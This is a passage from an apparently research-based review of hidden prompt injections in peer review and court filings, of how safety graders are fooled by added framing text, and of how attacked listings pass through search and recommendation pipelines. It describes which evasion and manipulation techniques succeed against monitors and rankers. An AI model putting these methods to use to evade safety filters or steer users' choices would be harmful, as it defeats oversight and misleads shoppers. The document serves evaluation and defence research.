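There is no evidence that any of these prompts got a paper accepted. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, found a handful of hidden prompts in papers it accepted for 2025, but some of those papers would have been accepted anyway. To tell whether a prompt made the difference, someone would need to know which reviews a model had written and what it would have written without the prompt. In Lin's brief test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for a negative or critical review.

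ICML's *Publication Ethics* page classifies a hidden prompt meant to get a good review as misconduct, even though the conference had banned its reviewers from using language models. It compares this to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept one. The organisers found the prompts about a week before the conference, so they let the papers stand and reported the authors to the conference's board.

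#### Conferences set their own traps

For its 2026 conference, ICML used the same technique to catch reviewers. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF for models to include two particular phrases in their reviews (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion.

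The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. After checking each case by hand, the organisers rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewer had broken the agreement. Agarwal and colleagues note that the method may catch only the most careless users, who paste in the PDF and copy out the result.

The trap is the best evidence that hidden text works outside the laboratory, because the text passed through whatever software the reviewers were using and changed what the models wrote. In tests shortly before the deadline, most leading models included the requested stock phrase more than 80% of the time. But a model has less reason to refuse a request for a stock phrase than a request to praise a bad paper, so the trap doesn't show how often a hidden prompt would have changed a recommendation.

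NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid similar prompts in its 2026 submissions. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw one after converting a submission from PDF to Word. He first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but changed his mind when he found a prompt in a second paper. The conference says it tells reviewers who notice the prompts not to penalise the papers.

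### Court filings

In late July 2026, a man representing himself in a privacy and discrimination lawsuit in Connecticut filed documents that contained instructions in white three-point type. The instructions told any AI model reading the filing to agree with it. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space and looked more closely.

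The judge, Walter Spader Jr., said that the court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the text had no model to influence there. He still condemned it in a 14-page decision on sanctions, saying that a party must address a court openly, where the other side can respond. The man told Koebler that he had been auditing the court's systems.

Two lawyers hid white text in a labour claim in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that Galileu, the court's AI tool, flagged the text. The judge fined the lawyers, and Sofia (2026), in *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial*, puts the fine at 84,000 reais, or about $16,000. A US court later cited the case.

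The lawyers may have written the text in the hope that the other side would draft its defence with a chatbot. The text was an instruction to contest the claim superficially and not to challenge the documents, and contesting a claim is the defendant's job. The judge, however, treated it as an attempt to manipulate the court's AI.

The claimant won part of the case because the defendant had defaulted, according to an article published by OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association. The outcome is therefore no evidence that the hidden text worked. If the text was aimed at the defendant's chatbot, there was no defence for it to weaken.

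The practice has since reached Brazil's Supreme Court, where two justices voted in September 2026 to fine a lawyer in the first such case there, according to Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*. The lawyer admitted hiding the text and said he had acted out of anguish. One of the justices, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI to write his votes. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reported on 1 October that the other, Alexandre de Moraes, had fined a lawyer 5,000 reais in a case over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on government buildings. None of the reports identifies a ruling that hidden text changed.

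Brazilian courts have also begun to write rules on hidden prompts. CIJMG (2026), the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts, treats citing cases that a chatbot made up as negligence, but it treats hidden prompts as deliberate fraud, which a lawyer can't excuse by blaming the software. Acre's state court adopted the guidance in July 2026, along with a security protocol against prompt injection (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre, *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026*, 2026).

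## Tests on safety graders

A person eventually read the document in the court cases, but nobody reads most of the messages that a safety grader labels, so its mistakes are easy to miss. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using a safety grader to filter live messages and using one to count successful attacks in an experiment.

When a safety grader is used as a filter, a wrong verdict lets through one harmful reply or blocks one harmless one. Errors have wider effects in an experiment, because the verdicts are the results, and other researchers use them to choose attacks and defences. For example, a grader that labels refusals as harmful makes a weak attack look strong and a safe model look dangerous.

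The errors also differ between tested models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, had its own way of replying safely. Two graders often labelled those replies harmful, which made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was. They rarely made this mistake with other models.

Nguyen and colleagues show that the choice of grader can change how attacks rank. They scored 150 cases for each of eight attacks with a fine-tuned classifier and with a Qwen3 model that followed a detailed rubric. Wrapping the request in fiction had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37% under Qwen3. Translating the request into rarely used languages had a success rate of 63% under the classifier, the highest of the eight attacks, and 3% under Qwen3.

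### Two audits from 2025

Eiras and colleagues gave four open safety graders 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies that people had already labelled. They had another model retell the replies in different styles, and a new human check matched at least 99% of the original labels. In a second test, they added harmless text around the original replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each grader labelled safe.

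| Grader | Original | Retold as a story | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 28 | 90 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 100 | 100 |

Each reply counts for two percentage points here, so the smaller differences mean little. WildGuard was the most accurate of the four on the original replies, but it labelled all 100 replies safe once harmless text followed them, a change too large to be chance. The HarmBench classifier was the most robust to additions of moderate length, but it missed 94% of the harmful replies when the researchers extended the text to at least 8,000 characters.

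A planted command to label the reply safe had almost no effect on these four graders, but it nearly reversed the verdicts of Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters. The share of harmful replies that Selene Mini missed rose from 6% to 90%, and the share of harmless replies it flagged rose from 16% to 90%. It could apparently still tell harmful replies from harmless ones but mixed up the labels. An attacker would still get harmful text through, but an operator would notice that the filter was blocking nearly everything harmless.

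Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied pairwise safety judging, in which a model says which of two replies is safer or calls a tie. They tested 11 models on 2,303 pairs. In one experiment, they paired each reply with a copy that opened with an apology but was otherwise identical, so the right verdict was always a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copies' win rate was 97 percentage points higher than the originals'. With Cohere's Command R, the originals' win rate was 49 points higher, and with the larger Command R Plus, the two rates were almost equal.

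The paper's headline figure of 98% comes from this experiment. It overstates the practical effect, because a very small difference can change the verdict of a pairwise judge that avoids ties. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used real pairs from two different chatbots and added the apology to all of one chatbot's replies, its win rate moved by at most 15 points, while swapping the order of the replies moved it by up to 29. A 15-point shift would still be enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

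They also found that agreement with human labels did not predict resistance to these additions. This is probably because safe replies often contain an apology. A grader that has merely learned to look for apologies will agree with people on ordinary data, but not on harmful replies that contain one.

### Nine additions that leave the reply unchanged

Zhou and colleagues ran the most careful test of this weakness. Rewriting a reply can change its meaning, so they only added fixed text before or after it and used a program to check that every character of the reply was still there. They used 600 replies, half harmful and half refusals, from the public records of the JailbreakBench benchmark.

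Six of the nine additions are meant to make a harmful reply look safe, and three are meant to make a refusal look dangerous. Five of the nine only change the tone, such as by adding a disclaimer or a moral lecture. The other four also make a claim, such as that the reply is a refusal or part of a course. The distinction matters because a critic could argue that a false claim changes what the message says, but that objection doesn't apply to a disclaimer.

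The eight graders were a keyword program, four general chat models (GPT-4o-mini counts twice because it was run with two different grading prompts) and two models built for filtering, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The table gives the percentage flip rates on harmful replies for five of the eight.

| Addition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, stricter prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
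|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token refusal | 19.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| Claim of an educational purpose | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Ethical reflection | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Imitation of reasoning | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Moralizing close | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adding the token refusal flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts (20%), compared with a noise floor of 0.5%. The same text added to the same replies flipped only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts. Llama Guard 4's weak point was the educational claim, which had little effect on GPT-4o-mini. Testing with only one addition could therefore have missed the weakness in either GPT-4o-mini or Llama Guard 4.

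Some additions made graders more accurate. With the moralizing close added, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies that it had missed in the clean run, and it missed none that it had caught before.

Zhou and colleagues say that DeepSeek's flip rate, at most 3.5%, is below its noise floor of 4.8%. This comparison slightly understates the attack's effect relative to noise, because the noise floor is the share of replies whose verdicts were not all the same in three runs, while a flip rate compares two runs. With only two possible verdicts, whenever three runs disagree, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so the noise floor for two runs is two-thirds of 4.8%, or 3.2%. DeepSeek's flips are still too few to distinguish from noise. The correction does not matter for GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, because their largest flip rates are many times their noise floors.

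Running the grader several times and taking the majority verdict does little to help. When Zhou and colleagues did this with three runs per altered reply, the 19.9% figure fell only to 18.2%. With Llama Guard 4 and the educational claim, 11.9% of the correct verdicts flipped in all three runs.

#### What the stricter prompt changed

The second and third columns of the table come from the same model, so the prompt must account for the drop from 19.9% to 1.7%, but it is less clear which part of the prompt caused it. The stricter version tells the grader to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. But the first version also told it to judge content over tone, and warned that a refusal followed by harmful detail counts as unsafe. The stricter version is also shorter and omits the first version's explicit questions about whether the reply refuses and whether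 it gives usable harmful content. Any of these differences could have helped. The stricter prompt also led to slightly more errors on refusals with an added lecture, with the grader wrongly flagging 2.3% of them, compared with 0.4% under the first prompt.

#### Which replies flipped

GPT-4o-mini's flip rate under the token refusal was 39% for replies written by the open model Vicuna-13B, 26% for Llama-2-7B, and 8% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all four models began equally harmful replies with a refusal, this grader would make Vicuna look much safer than GPT-4. By topic, the rate was 46% for disinformation and zero for malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose better than into code. There were only 17 malware replies, though, so the true rate for malware could be well above zero.

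Two people checked a sample of the flips, and one of them confirmed that 90 of 100 were the grader's error. The other ten were all refusals that did contain harmful content, so every checked flip from harmful to safe was a real mistake. However, about half of the sample came from the keyword program, whose results don't match its description. It supposedly labels a reply safe if it finds a refusal phrase, so adding a token refusal to harmful replies should have flipped all its correct verdicts on them, but the reported rate is zero. The 90% figure partly depends on the keyword program's results, but the findings about language models don't.

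The graders were mostly small or mid-sized models, so stronger ones may do better. One grader, gpt-oss-safeguard, resisted all nine additions.

#### Are purpose-built graders safer?

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends purpose-built graders over chat models for scoring. Gao added four kinds of harmless framing around harmful replies that each grader had correctly flagged. At least one framing flipped 57% to 100% of the verdicts by three small chat models, depending on the model, but only 3.4% of those by the HarmBench classifier. The 100% figure comes from only 16 replies, because that chat model had correctly flagged so few.

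The HarmBench classifier was much weaker against an attacker who had its weights. A gradient search that added 20 tokens and ran for at most 50 steps flipped 21 of 30 confident verdicts. WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 are also purpose-built, yet each failed against plain text that anyone could write. The HarmBench classifier's resistance therefore seems to be more a property of that model than of purpose-built classifiers in general.

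### Is the accuracy of safety graders no better than chance?

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that safety graders used in adversarial tests do only slightly better than a coin flip on average, even without any text aimed at the grader.

Their explanation is that developers test graders on one kind of reply and researchers use them on another. The replies can differ in three ways. An attack may distort the model's writing, sometimes into near-gibberish (attack shift). Different models write in different styles (model shift). Some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others, such as open threats of violence (data shift).

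To test this, they took 100 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench and sent them to four open models, both unaltered and with four attacks. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT scored the replies. People then rated the flagged replies on a scale of 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. A partial answer with caveats earned a 3. Instructions that wouldn't work still counted as harmful if the model had tried to comply.

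The researchers then ran four other graders on 2,746 of these replies, balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of Gemma-3-27B's. Moving the threshold for "harmful" would not have helped much. For one grader, JailJudge, the probability of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance) across the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

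#### The sample figures

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the number of labelled replies as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The correct number must be 6,642, since the researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and paid annotators to label another 4,272. The abstract on the ICML website also gives 6,642. The paper appeared at ICML as a poster.

The paper also makes a more important mistake by swapping two percentages. It describes the sample as fairly balanced, with 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The paper also reports that the number of replies falls as the rating rises, which confirms that the harmful ones were the minority. So human readers judged nearly four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged to be harmless.

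#### What the filter left out

To save money, the researchers did not label replies that StrongREJECT had rated safe, since most of those replies are plain refusals that any grader gets right. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the easy cases. Suppose a grader sees 1,000 replies, is right about all 900 refusals, and guesses on the other 100, getting half of them right. Its accuracy is 95% overall but 50% on the replies this study would have kept.

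The harmless half of the test set is also unusually hard, because it contains only replies that one grader had already misjudged, and other graders will often misjudge the same replies.

Tests without this filter give much higher figures for the same HarmBench classifier. Gao measured 90% accuracy on 596 human-labelled replies, although HarmBench's developers had built that set to validate the classifier. Eiras and colleagues measured 83% on their 100 replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports 88% on 400 replies.

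Mu's second dataset is a better comparison, because 22% of its 330 replies are harmful, the same share as in the coin-flip study, and none are refusals. A grader called JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions, was 95% accurate on it, and a grader that gives a single overall verdict was 86% accurate. Labelling every reply harmless would have been 78% accurate, so 86% is only a modest improvement, and more than a third of the replies the single-verdict grader flagged were harmless. Still, both graders did clearly better than guessing, so leaving out refusals is not enough to explain the coin-flip result. Selecting replies that another grader had flagged probably explains much of it, and the choice of attacks and the labelling rules may explain some of the rest.

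The headline is too broad as a description of safety graders in general, but it does apply to the replies they flag as harmful. These matter a great deal because studies calculate attack success rates from the number of flagged replies. If most of those replies are harmless, the published rate is wrong, even if the grader classifies thousands of refusals correctly.

### Correcting a success rate for the grader's errors

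Schwinn and colleagues correct the reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. On Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had seemed the strongest attack, but after the correction it was the weakest. Best-of-N randomly changes the spelling of a request and retries, up to 10,000 times in this study. With that many independent tries, even a grader that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in a thousand is almost certain to make at least one such error.

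Their filter is a strength here, because labelling the replies that StrongREJECT flagged is exactly how one would measure its precision. But the correction removes only one of the two kinds of error. By the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, a study reports on average $\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. Precision is the first term divided by the whole sum, so

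$$\text{reported rate} \times \text{precision} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha.$$

The corrected rate excludes false alarms, but it also omits the successes that the grader missed. In Gao's measurements, the HarmBench classifier recognised 97% of harmful replies, so its corrected rate would be very close to the true one. Qwen2.5-7B recognised only 17%, so its corrected rate would be about a sixth of the true one, despite its precision of 94%.

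A correction for both kinds of error solves the same formula for $\alpha$:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

This equation, using each system's own error rates, gives 50% for both of the equally vulnerable systems that scored 46% and 60% in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate the two error rates from a set of replies labelled by both people and the grader. That set must include replies the grader judged safe, which the coin-flip study did not collect.

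*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the equation's result becomes unstable as the denominator shrinks, which happens when the grader is close to guessing. If a grader flags 55% of harmful replies and 45% of harmless ones, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of ten points in the result, and no formula can correct for a grader that inaccurate.

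Schwinn and colleagues also advise against stopping at the first flagged reply to a request. If 22% of flagged replies are truly harmful and each is independent of the others, the chance that the attack really worked is 22% with one flagged reply, 71% with five and 92% with ten. A grader may make the same mistake on similar replies, so the real gain is probably smaller. Because an attack needs only one real success per request, the simple correction of multiplying by the precision of a single reply overcorrects when the attack has produced several flagged replies.

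### When several graders agree

A researcher who doubts one grader might trust a verdict on which several agree. To check this, Schwinn and colleagues defined a concordance score. If a share $p$ of the graders labels a reply harmful, the score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

with $0\log_2 0$ taken as 0. Four graders who all agree give a score of 1, a three-to-one split gives 0.19 and an even split gives 0. The researchers averaged the score over the replies to each of the 100 requests and compared it with the graders' accuracy.

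High agreement among the graders did not reliably mean high accuracy. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The researchers also measured the fourth grader's accuracy on replies that the other three had all misjudged. It fell sharply, to 17% in one case, whereas it would have stayed about the same if the graders' mistakes had been independent. Such shared errors limit how much a committee of graders can help.

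*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety graders on Chinese questions and answers. All seven missed most of the harmful replies that hid their message in an acrostic, where the first characters of the lines spell it out. Other weaknesses were specific to a single grader. An average score would not show which weaknesses were shared and which were specific to one grader.

Requiring graders to agree lowers the reported success rates of attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) rescored attacks spanning several turns of conversation and counted a success only if three graders agreed. The rates fell most for attacks whose inventors had used a lenient yes-or-no grader. Requiring agreement makes the comparison between attacks fairer, but it can't show that the remaining successes are real.

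As an alternative, Schwinn and colleagues offer a set of 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate. Average accuracy on these is 70%, up from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a caption. Some of the rise is due to selection, because they chose the requests by the graders' accuracy on the same data. A benchmark limited to requests that are easy to grade would also leave out kinds of harm that are harder to grade.

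Two graders can disagree even when both read the reply correctly. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku labelled most replies in one category unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields at all. Other models applied no such rule. Operators may not be able to settle such disagreements by writing the rule into the prompt. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the prompt's definition of safety differed from their own. The stricter prompt that helped GPT-4o-mini called for more careful use of a familiar definition, which may be easier than adopting a new one.

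## Tests on a whole search pipeline

In a search or shopping assistant, the ranker is usually the second of three stages, and the user may never see its output. Amazon, for example, says its shopping assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes an answer from documents that a search has just fetched.

1. The retriever compares the query with every document in an index and keeps a small set of candidates.
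2. The ranker puts the candidates in order and passes on the best few.
3. The answer writer, a language model, reads those few and writes the recommendation.

Real systems may have more stages. Bratseth, writing for the search-software company Vespa, quotes the search company Perplexity's description of its own system, in which fast scorers narrow down the candidates before slower, more accurate rankers make the final selection.

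An attacked page has to pass every stage of the search pipeline, including retrieval. Adding text to a page changes how well it matches the query, so the attack itself may stop the retriever from finding the page. Most tests of rankers and recommenders don't measure this effect because they start with the page already in the prompt.

### Fixed candidates and a rebuilt index

*Can It Reach the Generator?* measures this effect. It is by Yin and the same three co-authors who tested the marker attacks on rankers. They used Amazon's ESCI collection, in which people have labelled products as exact matches, substitutes, complements or irrelevant for real shopping queries. From 1,294 queries with at least 40 labelled products, they drew 200 for each of two retrievers. One was the keyword method BM25. The other used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) and scores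 a document $d$ for a query $q$ by how closely their vectors point the same way:

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}.$$

The retriever passed ten products to a listwise ranker, the ranker passed five to the answer writer, and the answer writer recommended three. Qwen3-8B did both the ranking and the writing. The target was the product ranked tenth in the clean run, and in a second round it was the product ranked sixth. Neither would normally have reached the answer writer.

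The researchers tested each attack in two ways. In the fixed-candidate test, they put the attacked listing in the ranker's input whether or not the retriever would have found it. In the end-to-end test, they added the attacked listing to the product collection, rebuilt the index and ran all three stages. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the target.

### One attack from start to finish

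The measured effect of Qian and colleagues' criterion-replacement text, which declares the marked passage the most relevant, depends heavily on the choice of test. The counts below are for BM25 and the products in tenth place.

| Stage reached by the attacked listing | Fixed candidates | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| The ranker's ten candidates | 200 (100%) | 101 (50.5%) |
| The answer writer's five products | 130 (65.0%) | 31 (15.5%) |
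| The three recommendations | 82 (41.0%) | 24 (12.0%) |

Half of the listings dropped out at the first stage because the added text has little to do with any shopping query. BM25 gives a word less weight in a longer document. With common settings, if a listing of average length contains a query word once and an attack doubles its length without repeating the word, the word's contribution to the score falls by 29%. An embedding model computes one vector for the whole listing, so unrelated sentences move the vector away from the query. This weakened the attack less than BM25 did, and 68% of the listings passed the first stage.

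The paper attributes the attack's collapse to retrieval, but retrieval explains only part of it. If nothing else had changed, half of the 82 successes would have remained, or about 41, but only 24 did. The end-to-end rate is a product of three shares:

$$\frac{101}{200}\times\frac{31}{101}\times\frac{24}{31} = 0.505\times 0.307\times 0.774 = 0.12.$$

The ranker promoted 31% of the listings that reached it, compared with 65% in the fixed-candidate test. A likely reason for the difference is the listings' position in the ranker's input. The fixed-candidate test put every target last, where this attack works best, while real retrieval could put it anywhere among the ten candidates.

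A tester who records only that 12% of attacks got through the whole pipeline can't tell which stage stopped the rest. Counting the attacks that get through each stage shows which stage provides the protection, and so which one the operator can't safely replace without a new test.

### Which attacks survived

The researchers tested seven attacks. In three, a language model wrote the text. One of these was the tree search from Pfrommer and colleagues. The other two came from *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), by Jin and colleagues; one imitates a customer's review, and the other a step-by-step argument for choosing the product. Three more attacks used gradients. The table shows the percentage of tenth-place targets that ended up among the recommendations, first with fixed candidates and then end to end.

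| Attack | Retrieved by BM25 | Recommended, BM25 | Retrieved by embeddings | Recommended, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion replacement | 50.5 | 41.0 → 12.0 | 68.0 | 46.0 → 17.5 |
| Review style | 89.5 | 51.5 → 46.5 | 95.0 | 58.5 → 47.0 |
| Argument style | 91.0 | 44.5 → 48.0 | 98.5 | 54.5 → 59.0 |
| Tree search | 89.5 | 57.0 → 39.5 | 87.0 | 56.5 → 41.0 |
| StealthRank | 74.0 | 2.0 → 1.0 | 79.5 | 2.5 → 1.0 |
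| RAF | 78.0 | 1.5 → 2.5 | 75.5 | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| STS | 66.5 | 2.0 → 0.5 | 76.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 |

The attacks written by a language model kept success rates of roughly 40% to 59%. They add sentences about the product and the shopper's needs, so the listing still matches the query. The argument-style text repeats the query several times, which makes retrievers rank it higher. Tamber and Lin found a similar effect in rankers when they pasted queries into unrelated passages. The tree search's success rate fell more because its pushy sales talk often did not get the listing into the ranker's top five.

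The gradient attacks ended at 0.5% to 2.5%. They had already failed with fixed candidates, where none exceeded 2.5%, although the paper describes the result as a collapse in the pipeline. About three-quarters of the listings got through retrieval, but the ranker then left them near the bottom. The researchers had prepared the texts using the weights of Qwen3-8B, the model under attack, but had optimised them to change a written recommendation rather than a ranker's ordering. They also halved the usual number of steps for STS to save computing time. The result adds to the doubts that Xing and colleagues raised about StealthRank, but it doesn't show that an attacker who had the weights and optimised against the ranker would fail.

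The gradient attacks were also slower. They took 18 to 40 minutes per query on a high-end graphics processor, while each language-model attack took about four hours for all 200 queries, or just over a minute per query.

#### The product that nearly made it

The paper concludes that earlier tests "substantially overstated" the danger. Its appendix, which covers the products in sixth place, gives a different picture.

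| Attack | Recommended, BM25 | Recommended, embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion replacement | 48.0 → 28.0 | 42.5 → 30.0 |
| Review style | 60.0 → 65.0 | 56.0 → 67.5 |
| Argument style | 57.0 → 63.5 | 55.0 → 75.5 |
| Tree search | 57.5 → 55.0 | 54.5 → 57.5 |
| Average of all seven | 34.3 → 32.0 | 31.4 → 34.1 |

With embedding retrieval, attacks did slightly better on average end to end than with fixed candidates. The argument-style attack gained 20 points, so a fixed-candidate test would have greatly understated its effect for this target. The shop most likely to try such an attack may well have a product that just misses the recommendations, and a real retriever gives the operator little protection against such a shop.

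These rates measure the seller's gain but not whether the shopper was harmed. The researchers balanced the sample so that a quarter of the tenth-place targets were exact matches for the query, and recommending one may do the shopper no harm. However, the review-style and argument-style attacks also worked on irrelevant products.

#### Two stages with opposite preferences

The ranker often helped the attacker. In a preliminary test without the retriever, the researchers gave the answer writer all ten candidates, either directly or after the ranker had reordered them. Reordering raised the success of criterion replacement and the three language-model attacks by an average of 25.5 percentage points. Cutting the list to five then lowered success by an average of 4.6 points across all seven attacks. The tree search lost 17 points at that step, which left it less successful than with no ranker.

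To test the effect of position, the researchers swapped the attacked product with another, so that they tested the same listing in both sixth and tenth place. They then ran the ranker and the answer writer separately on the same ten products. The table gives the percentage of tenth-place targets that reached the top three.

| Attack | Ranker, listing sixth → tenth | Answer writer, listing sixth → tenth |
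|---|---|---|
| Criterion replacement | 31.2 → 66.2 | 13.0 → 11.0 |
| Review style | 43.5 → 61.5 | 40.2 → 30.2 |
| Argument style | 42.8 → 58.8 | 39.2 → 30.5 |
| Tree search | 40.0 → 57.8 | 86.5 → 77.5 |

Attacks worked better late in the ranker's input but early in the answer writer's. Since Qwen3-8B did both jobs, the difference must come from the tasks and prompts. The ranker received each product in a separate message and had to order all ten, while the answer writer saw a single list and picked three. The paper links the first pattern to models' tendency to neglect the middle of a long input, and the second to a known bias towards the first items in a list, but it didn't test either explanation.

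The two preferences can reinforce each other. The ranker is most likely to promote an attack at the end of its input, and promotion moves the attack to the front of the answer writer's input, where it is again most effective. Criterion replacement depends on promotion by the ranker, because the answer writer alone seldom followed this attack. The tree search, by contrast, fooled the answer writer far more easily than the ranker.

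### Other models and other kinds of page

The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It used one model for both ranking and writing, one collection of short product listings, and one attacked listing at a time. A real shop's system may also use sales figures and customer ratings, which a seller can't change by editing a description. The attacks were not adaptive, meaning nobody revised them after seeing where in the pipeline they failed.

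SIREN, by Caville and colleagues, covers different models and full-length pages. In this study, Claude models recommended businesses from edited web pages. Overall, the target business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Eight techniques that had done well on the first two queries succeeded in 22 of 32 trials on two new queries. But the pages were already in the prompt, so these results correspond to the fixed-candidate column of the product study.

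There are still reasons to think SIREN's edits would often get through. The most successful edits were claims about the business, which keep a page on its subject, as the review-style text did for products. The edited pages were also long, with 45 to 348 links each, so a few extra sentences would probably change their match with a query much less than they would change a short listing's.

SIREN also gives some evidence about the conversion of web pages into plain text, a step that the product study left out. Of 110 pages captured with Anthropic's tools, 101 still had lines of metadata (descriptions that a browser doesn't display) and 96 had the text descriptions of images. None contained HTML comments. Claims or lists planted in ordinary metadata lines put the business first in 9 of 16 trials. But Caville and colleagues added these lines after the conversion, so the same lines might not have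 survived it.

The choice of model that writes the answer can matter more than any of this. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that could search repeatedly before answering questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced either the first or the first three of ten search results with planted ones and counted how often each model recommended the attacker's product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so in 264 attacked cases, while Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4% of them.

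| What the attacker planted | Average success over 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Attack success rose with the number of distinct sources, but not when the same source was repeated. Tests with a single attacked page can therefore understate what a determined promoter could do. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) describes this method, with a promoter spreading many posts about one subject across sites that language models often cite.

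The zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 should be interpreted cautiously, because in SIREN the newer Claude Sonnet 5 put the attacker's business first in about a quarter of the trials that covered all the techniques. The two studies used different tasks and attackers. SIREN's attacker kept revising the page, whereas Chen and colleagues used texts prepared in advance. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the planted pages would appear at the top of the search results.

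### Pages written to please the ranker

In the product study, the attacks that failed had targeted only one stage. Qian and colleagues designed criterion replacement for rankers, and the gradient attacks targeted the written recommendation. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests documents written to pass both the retriever and the ranker. The attacker plants five documents for each question to make a question-answering system give a particular wrong answer. The retriever fetches 100 candidates and the ranker keeps five. The table shows how often the system gave the wrong answer on 500 real Google queries, with Llama3-8B writing the answers.

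| Planted documents | No ranker | With a ranker |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to give the wrong answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| The question followed by a false passage (PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack) | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| The question followed by a passage written to suit rankers | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| The same passage with characters altered to raise the ranker's score | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The first row is weaker evidence for using a ranker as a filter than it looks, because the ranker was MiniLM, a small model that reads the question and a document together and outputs a relevance score. MiniLM can't carry out instructions, so it treats a planted command as irrelevant text. Qwen3-8B can carry them out, which is probably why it promoted criterion replacement in the product study. An operator who replaces a small scoring model with a chat model may get a better ranking but lose this protection.

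Yang and colleagues also appended the question to every candidate before ranking, so that documents that already contained it gained no advantage. That step may partly explain MiniLM's success against the older attacks, since Tamber and Lin raised passages in MiniLM's ranking just by pasting in the query.

Writing the passages in the third row required no access to the ranker. GPT-4o wrote them to answer the question immediately, in a confident, encyclopedic tone, with plausible context and no digressions. A good ranker ranks passages with these qualities highly because legitimate passages that answer a question have them too. Making the character changes in the last row required access to the ranker's weights, but they altered only about 1.3% of the text.

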